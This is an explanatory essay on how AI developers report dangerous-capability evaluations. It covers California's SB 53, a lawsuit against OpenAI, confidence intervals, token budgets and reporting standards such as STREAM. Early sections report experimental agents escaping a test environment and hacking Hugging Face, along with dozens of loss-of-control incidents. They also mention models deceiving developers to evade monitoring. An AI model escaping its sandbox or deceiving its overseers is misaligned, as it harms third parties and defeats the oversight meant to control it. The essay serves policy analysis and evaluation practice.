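In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early public accusation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework requires special safeguards for such models. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

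The accusation was about safeguards, not an inaccurate score, but it reveals an awkward incentive. OpenAI's high rating triggered the requirement its critics held it to, whereas a developer whose weak tests led to a low rating would not have faced that requirement.

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold of the law, SB 53. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

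California's SB 53 currently requires developers to publish a transparency report only when they release a model, so an experimental model can be dangerous for months before the public sees any test results. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

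#### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging misleading statements as well as inadequate safeguards. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The state alleges that OpenAI in fact broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

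These alleged misstatements concern how safely OpenAI ran its tests, not what the models scored. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models had "advanced cyber capabilities" and the company knew it. The complaint is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat a developer that had underestimated its model.

The heading of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to deceive the public, so this law may be easier to use than a ban with a good-faith exception. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would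 equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but the state is also seeking restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

According to Xinhua, the complaint also says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The difference doesn't by itself prove deception, since OpenAI may have discovered some incidents later or never presented the 27 as a complete list. If it implied that the list was complete, the public count would be a half-truth.

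Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### When a regulatory report contradicts a prospectus

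A report that satisfies a regulator can cause trouble for a developer when someone compares it with what the company told investors. Suppose the developer in Variant B sends New York a confidential summary that includes the 45% result. A month later, it publishes a prospectus that gives only the 12% score and says the model lacks advanced hacking ability. Investors who obtained the summary would learn about the 45% result. The summary's date would show that the company had this result before it sold the shares, and the names on it might show which executives knew.

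A company could face claims under both an AI law and securities or consumer law for the same inconsistency, which Pao and colleagues call "dual misrepresentation risk". They cite the suit over Cruise's driverless taxis, in which investors relied partly on what the company had told regulators.

The regulatory record is hard to obtain. Investors usually have to allege fraud in detail before a court lets them demand internal documents, and California keeps its summaries of internal-use risk out of public records. A published transparency report is easier to use, and a government lawsuit can reveal the rest of the record, as California's lawsuit revealed OpenAI's count of incidents.

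The new laws may also make it harder for executives to say they didn't know. SB 53 requires large developers to let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously within the company, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Connecticut has passed a similar requirement for quarterly summaries. Pao and colleagues think investors could use these summaries to argue that a company knew its public statements were false.

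Two documents can report different results without contradicting each other. A company could truthfully report 45% to a regulator worried about well-funded attackers and 12% to investors interested in ordinary customers. It can prevent most misunderstandings by stating the test conditions in both.

Pao and colleagues recommend that companies use the same terms for every audience and record the factual basis for each claim before making it. Both steps would help readers. They also suggest using plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because a court is less likely to measure it against a formal definition. That may protect the company, but "we take a responsible approach to cyber risk" is much less useful to an investor than an evaluation score reported with its token budget.

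Frank warnings to investors can also become evidence in other suits. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's amended prospectus, which warned that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The groups use such statements to argue that the companies know how dangerous their products are, so their case depends on the warning being true.

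### Standards for the tests themselves

California may eventually regulate testing more directly. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California has also passed laws setting standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). An auditor who only checked the developer's arithmetic would approve the 12% score in Variant A. To catch the problem, the auditor would also have to check whether the budget was large enough to support the conclusion.

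One federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further by having the government do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy and prohibit developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part. Regulators would depend less on developers' own testing, but government testers with small budgets could also underestimate what a model can do.

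## How a report should state its uncertainty

A correctly counted score of 12 out of 100 can still be a poor guide to what a model can do, for three reasons. The model might have scored differently on other tasks of the same kind, a better test might have shown more of its ability, and the tasks might be a poor substitute for real hacking. A report has to address each problem separately, because evidence that settles one can be useless for the others.

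| Uncertainty | Question | How a report can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Would other tasks or runs give another score under the same conditions? | A confidence interval, with the number of tasks and runs |
| Elicitation shortfall | Would a better test give a higher score? | Scores under several setups, and a list of what nobody tried |
| Validity | Does the test stand for the real activity? | A list of the differences, and evidence from outside the test |

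### Sampling error

Testers usually express sampling error as a 95% confidence interval. They calculate it by a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true success rate about 95% of the time. For success rates, a good choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a model solves x of n tasks, p is x/n and z is 1.96, then:

center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

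margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 of 100, the center is 13.4% and the margin is 6.4 points, which gives an interval of about 7% to 20%. For the 9 of 20 in Variant B's hidden trial, the center is 45.8% and the margin is 20 points, which gives an interval of about 26% to 66%. The intervals don't overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the scores.

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, recommends intervals for almost all evaluations. In its *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%. ISED warns that a rival with 87 correct answers may not be better, since the two intervals overlap. But if both models took the same questions, overlap alone doesn't show whether one is better. Suppose the rival correctly answered the same 83 questions and six more. The intervals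 would still overlap, but if the models were equally good, there would be only about a 3% chance that one model would be right on all six questions where their results differed.

An interval also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in its paper AI 800-3. The first is performance on one fixed set of questions, and the second is performance on similar questions. Executive Gov, a news site about the US government, notes that the two measures need different calculations.

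Suppose the model always solves the same 12 hacking tasks and always fails the other 88. If the developer ran the set five times, it would record 60 successes in 500 attempts, which would give a Wilson interval of 9% to 15%. But the extra runs add no information about how the model would do on new tasks, so the interval for new tasks should still be 7% to 20%.

#### When the model solves nothing

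When a model never succeeds, testers can use a simpler calculation called the rule of three. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model that fails all 100 of 100 independent trials could still have a success rate of up to about 3%.

Even a 3% success rate means about 30 successes in 1,000 attempts. The trials used to estimate that rate have to be independent. A hundred attempts at one task, or at copies of the same software flaw, provide much less evidence about hacking in general than attempts at a hundred unrelated tasks.

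#### Why the interval doesn't cover a larger budget

Wilson's formula does not include the token budget. The interval of 7% to 20% estimates how the model would do on similar tasks with one attempt and the same cap of 2.5 million tokens.

Running more tasks under that cap wouldn't show how the model would do with a larger budget. If the model solved 1,200 of 10,000 tasks, the interval would shrink to between 11.4% and 12.7%, but the developer still wouldn't know whether it would reach 45% with 50 million tokens. The rule of three has the same limit, since a model that fails 100 times without a command line might succeed often with one.

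### Elicitation shortfall

The developer can show how the score changed as the test improved, but no formula can turn a small-budget score into an estimate of what a better test would find. Confidence intervals can't provide that estimate because they work when the tested tasks are like a random sample of similar tasks, and untried setups are not a random sample.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance as a curve over computing budgets, describe the test conditions explicitly, and compare generations of models at matched budgets. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working out how to define a "minimum informative budget". It plans to check whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve has stopped increasing. METR points out that a single score can be enough when more computing makes little difference.

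A developer can get much of the curve of success rate against token limit from one set of long runs by recording how many tokens each success took. METR cautions that this matches the results of separate, shorter tests only if the model behaves the same way whatever its limit. A person with a week to finish a job may start differently from someone with a day. The report should therefore state whether the model knew its token limit.

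Suppose the records of the hidden trial show that the model solved 7 of the 20 tasks within 25 million tokens and 2 more before it reached 50 million. Its score rose from 35% to 45% in the last doubling of tokens, so 45% is best read as a minimum.

Suppose instead that all 9 successes came in the first half. The flat curve would be weak evidence that the score had levelled off. The model had another 25 million tokens for each of the 11 remaining tasks and solved none. With so few trials, the rule of three is slightly too cautious, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 24% on the chance of solving each task. That is consistent with a true gain of up to 13 points per doubling, so the developer couldn't tell a real plateau from the gain of nearly 8 points per doubling that the two original scores imply.

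Small weaknesses in a setup can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine settings, such as the prompt or the tools, let a model show 95% of its ability, together they would let it show only 63%. At 90% each, the figure would be 39%. The calculation assumes that the settings act independently, but in practice a good choice on one can make up for a poor choice on another. The calculation is still a reason to report all the settings and not just the budget.

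### Validity

A developer can measure a score precisely, with excellent elicitation, and still be wrong about what it means. NIST gives the example of testers claiming to have measured mathematical reasoning when they have measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

The tasks in the invented case are easier than real hacking in some ways, because someone has planted a flaw in each system and nobody is defending it. They are harder in another way, because the model works alone, while a criminal using it could offer suggestions when it got stuck. A report should list such differences and whether each probably raises or lowers the score. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove these differences.

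The answer format can matter too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to pick one correct answer from a list. When the test's designers asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress from o1 to o3.

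Human scores can help readers understand what a model's result means. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found that the model was ahead of human experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took the harder version of the test.

An uplift study is a more direct check. It measures how much better people do a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Meta ran one on hacking, with 62 volunteers. NIST's draft guidance on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence), is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

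### What the proposed standards require

Several organizations have proposed voluntary standards for reporting evaluations. The standards differ in which readers they serve and which of the three uncertainties they cover best.

| Standard | Written for | Main requirement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers' reports on chemical and biological tests | 28 criteria, from the threat in question to the final conclusion | Grades the report, not the test |
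| VERSIO-AI | Papers that test a named model on a practical task | 13 items, centered on the model version and its settings | Can't assess what authors left unreported |
| AISI's advice | Testers of AI agents | Curves over computing budgets, and a check for a plateau | Long runs can be expensive |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Technical staff who run automated benchmarks | Practices for choosing, running and reporting tests | Still a draft |

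STREAM and the NIST draft deal most directly with sampling error. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues require an interval or a similar measure, and for full credit they also require the number of runs. In its draft, NIST asks for confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov.

STREAM gives a developer partial credit for reporting elicitation if it lists its prompts, sampling methods, tools and scaffold. STREAM requires the token limit only for full credit, so the developer in the invented case could get partial credit without mentioning its limit.

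A more demanding STREAM item requires a developer to give its results under other major test conditions or state that it ran no such tests. In Variant A, where nobody tried a larger budget, the developer would have to say so. In Variant B, it would have to publish the 45% result or lie about having run the trial, rather than just leaving it out. STREAM would help less in Variants C and D. In Variant C, a cap in an appendix still counts as disclosed, and in Variant D, customers receive a separate summary.

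VERSIO-AI is a reporting checklist for papers in which researchers try out an existing model on a task. Medical journals already have standards for clinical trials and prediction models, but Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none covers these papers, the most common kind. They want journals to enforce the checklist and funders to make grants conditional on it.

STREAM sets the most extensive requirements for the conclusion. It requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their minds and, for full credit, whether they registered this with anyone beforehand. They must also predict how much better elicitation might raise performance over the next three to six months, disclose how long staff had to consider the results before release, and mention any notable disagreements. NIST's draft asks evaluators to qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralizing.

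By contrast, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. A developer could follow its guidance throughout and still conclude that a system "lacks advanced cyber capability".

NIST announced its draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Researchers at Princeton urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy, since a model with a good average may still fail unpredictably. Unpredictable failures matter most to buyers, and METR notes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%.

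#### How well developers comply

Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single test came close to meeting that many.

| Report | Best result for any one test (criteria at least partly met) |
|---|---|
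| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. They included no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete conditions that would have overturned the conclusion. For the virology test, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals, so each company could have improved its report by adding what its rivals had included.

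These grades are now old, and the companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed. All three graders helped write the standard, though they worked from a detailed rubric and invited the companies' safety teams to object. Because they chose companies that already disclosed a lot, the typical developer would probably have scored lower.

In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a running database of published scores, 78% of results leave out at least one relevant detail of the setup, most often output length. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose. The average grade fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases.

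### How readers respond to uncertainty

Developers may worry that readers will distrust a report that admits doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the researchers described the uncertainty in words, and little when they gave a numerical range.

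Probability words also mean different things to different people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) that many readers took such phrases to mean something much closer to 50%. A table of definitions didn't solve the problem, but readers understood the phrases better when the number was in the same sentence. A later study by Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries.

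A correct detail further down the page may not undo a misleading headline. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues gave people identical articles under different headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the past year but fallen substantially over a decade. A headline about the rise made readers worse at remembering the long-term fall, although they still drew sensible conclusions. A misleading headline on an opinion article about genetically modified food did distort readers' conclusions, even though the article contained the information they needed.

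Caveats can work when readers see them. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) found that caveats in science news made readers more cautious without making the stories less interesting (*Caveats in Science-Based News Stories Communicate Caution Without Lowering Interest*).

For a general audience, the evidence favors putting the main limit, such as the token cap, in the same sentence as the score or the next one, rather than in an appendix. It also favors stating the limit as a number where possible. However, none of these experiments used AI evaluations, and a regulator's technical staff may read more carefully than the public does.

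### The conclusion rewritten

The following statements replace "lacks advanced cyber capability" in Variant B. They assume that the developer's danger threshold is 40% of the tasks, the model's score was still rising at 50 million tokens, and the product's safety filters stayed on during both tests.

For a regulator:

> We cannot rule out advanced hacking ability. With 50 million tokens per attempt, the model solved 9 of 20 tasks without human help (45%; 95% interval 26% to 66%). Its score was still rising at that limit, so more tokens would probably raise it. With 2.5 million tokens, it solved 12 of 100 tasks. We left the safety filters on, allowed one attempt per task and did not fine-tune the model, so a determined attacker might do better. The tasks had planted flaws and no defenders, which made them easier than a real network. We would conclude that the model is below our 40% threshold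 if, after we had corrected these weaknesses in the test, it solved 30 or fewer of the 100 tasks and its score had stopped rising.

The figure of 30 comes from Wilson's formula, which would put the top of the interval just under 40% if the model solved 30 of 100 tasks.

For a buyer who wants to find weaknesses in a company network:

> With one attempt and our standard limit of 2.5 million tokens, we expect this model to solve about one in eight hacking exercises (it solved 12 of 100; 95% interval 7% to 20%). In a small trial with twenty times that limit, it solved 9 of 20. We have not tested it on working company networks, so we recommend trying it on your own systems before relying on it. The lower score is not a reason to let the model run unsupervised. We will revise this advice after we run all 100 exercises with the larger limit.

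For an investor:

> Our new model may have reached the level of hacking ability at which our policy requires stronger safeguards. With a large computing budget, it solved 9 of 20 test tasks (45%), which is above our 40% threshold, but the sample is too small to be sure (95% interval 26% to 66%). With a small budget, it solved 12 of 100. We have not tested whether fine-tuning or repeated attempts would raise either score. If a full test confirms the higher result, we expect extra security costs and may have to delay or restrict sales. If the test puts the model clearly below the threshold, we expect no such costs or limits on sales.

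All three statements include both scores. They differ in which score comes first and in what the reader should do about it.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

#### Detail can help attackers

Some details of a dangerous-capability test are risky to publish. People could use a list of successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, to misuse the model. Published test questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test useless. ISED therefore suggests that evaluators hold back a large share of their questions.

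But most of the details the rewritten statements add are harmless. A criminal learns little about how to break into a network from a token budget, a number of attempts or a confidence interval. McCaslin and colleagues do warn of "attention hazards", where a published result alerts people to a danger they hadn't considered. A report that a model solves 45% of hacking tasks might have that effect. The risk is probably small if anyone can already try the model, and larger if few people suspect it has the ability.

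A developer can put the rest in a confidential annex. ISED proposes separate levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. Public readers would still learn how experts built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if an independent body has seen them and the report includes that body's statement.

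A public report can also mislead when some results appear only in a confidential annex. If the developer in Variant B put the 45% result in an annex and published only the 12%, everyone except the regulator would be as misled as before. The developer can keep its prompts, tasks and scaffold secret, but it should at least disclose in the public report whether the withheld results point to a higher ability. An outside reviewer could confirm this in a sentence: "We have seen the withheld results, and they support the published conclusion."

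The value of that sentence depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who sees only the final report can't tell whether any trials are missing, so reviewers need the full list of tests, including unpublished ones, and preferably enough access to run their own. A developer that chooses and pays its reviewer might also prefer a lenient one. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose such relationships, which lets readers judge the risk but doesn't remove it. Government institutes are more independent, but any reviewer with only a few days before a release may miss a great deal.

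#### Thorough testing is costly

Reporting a test takes much less work than running it. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to cover what a careful tester already knows, and when they wrote their own examples, they found that many items took only a few sentences. The developer in the invented case could disclose its cap and its interval in one line.

Better tests cost money, and computing may not be the largest expense. STREAM's model answer for a human comparison describes 15 experts given up to eight hours each and paid $200 an hour. That could cost $24,000 before bonuses, compared with about $1,000 for running all 100 hacking tasks with 50 million tokens. A large developer can afford both, but a university group or a small company may not be able to.

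ISED says disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. STREAM lets developers explain why they have no human comparison or, if their models trail the leading ones, compare them with a stronger model instead. Cheaper methods may also help, and AISI is trying to forecast high-budget performance from short runs. Until those methods work, a developer that can't afford a test can say it didn't run the test and leave out any conclusion that depends on it. This costs nothing, but a company that wants to call its model safe may be reluctant to do it.

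#### Caveats can make a report useless, or serve as legal cover

A report with forty caveats can be as misleading as one with none, because readers won't find the caveat that matters. Lawyers may add general warnings, such as "evaluations may not capture all capabilities", to protect the company rather than inform readers.

The experiments on trust suggest that a few specific figures do little harm. A useful caveat tells readers how far the result could be wrong, or in which direction. For example, "The score was still rising when we stopped" tells them that the result may be too low. The developer can put the one or two caveats most likely to change a reader's decision next to the score, and the others in a later section.

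STREAM requires a report to state what would change its conclusion, which is a good way to guard against caveats that serve only as legal cover. A developer can add general warnings without committing itself to anything. If it writes that 31 successes out of 100 would stop it from calling the model safe, outsiders can run the test and hold it to that. A specific warning may also protect the developer in court, but this is not a reason to object to it, since it still gives readers the information they need.

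A caveat can't fix some conclusions. A developer that writes "The model lacks advanced cyber capability, although our budget was too small to tell" is still asserting something it doesn't know, and should leave that claim out.
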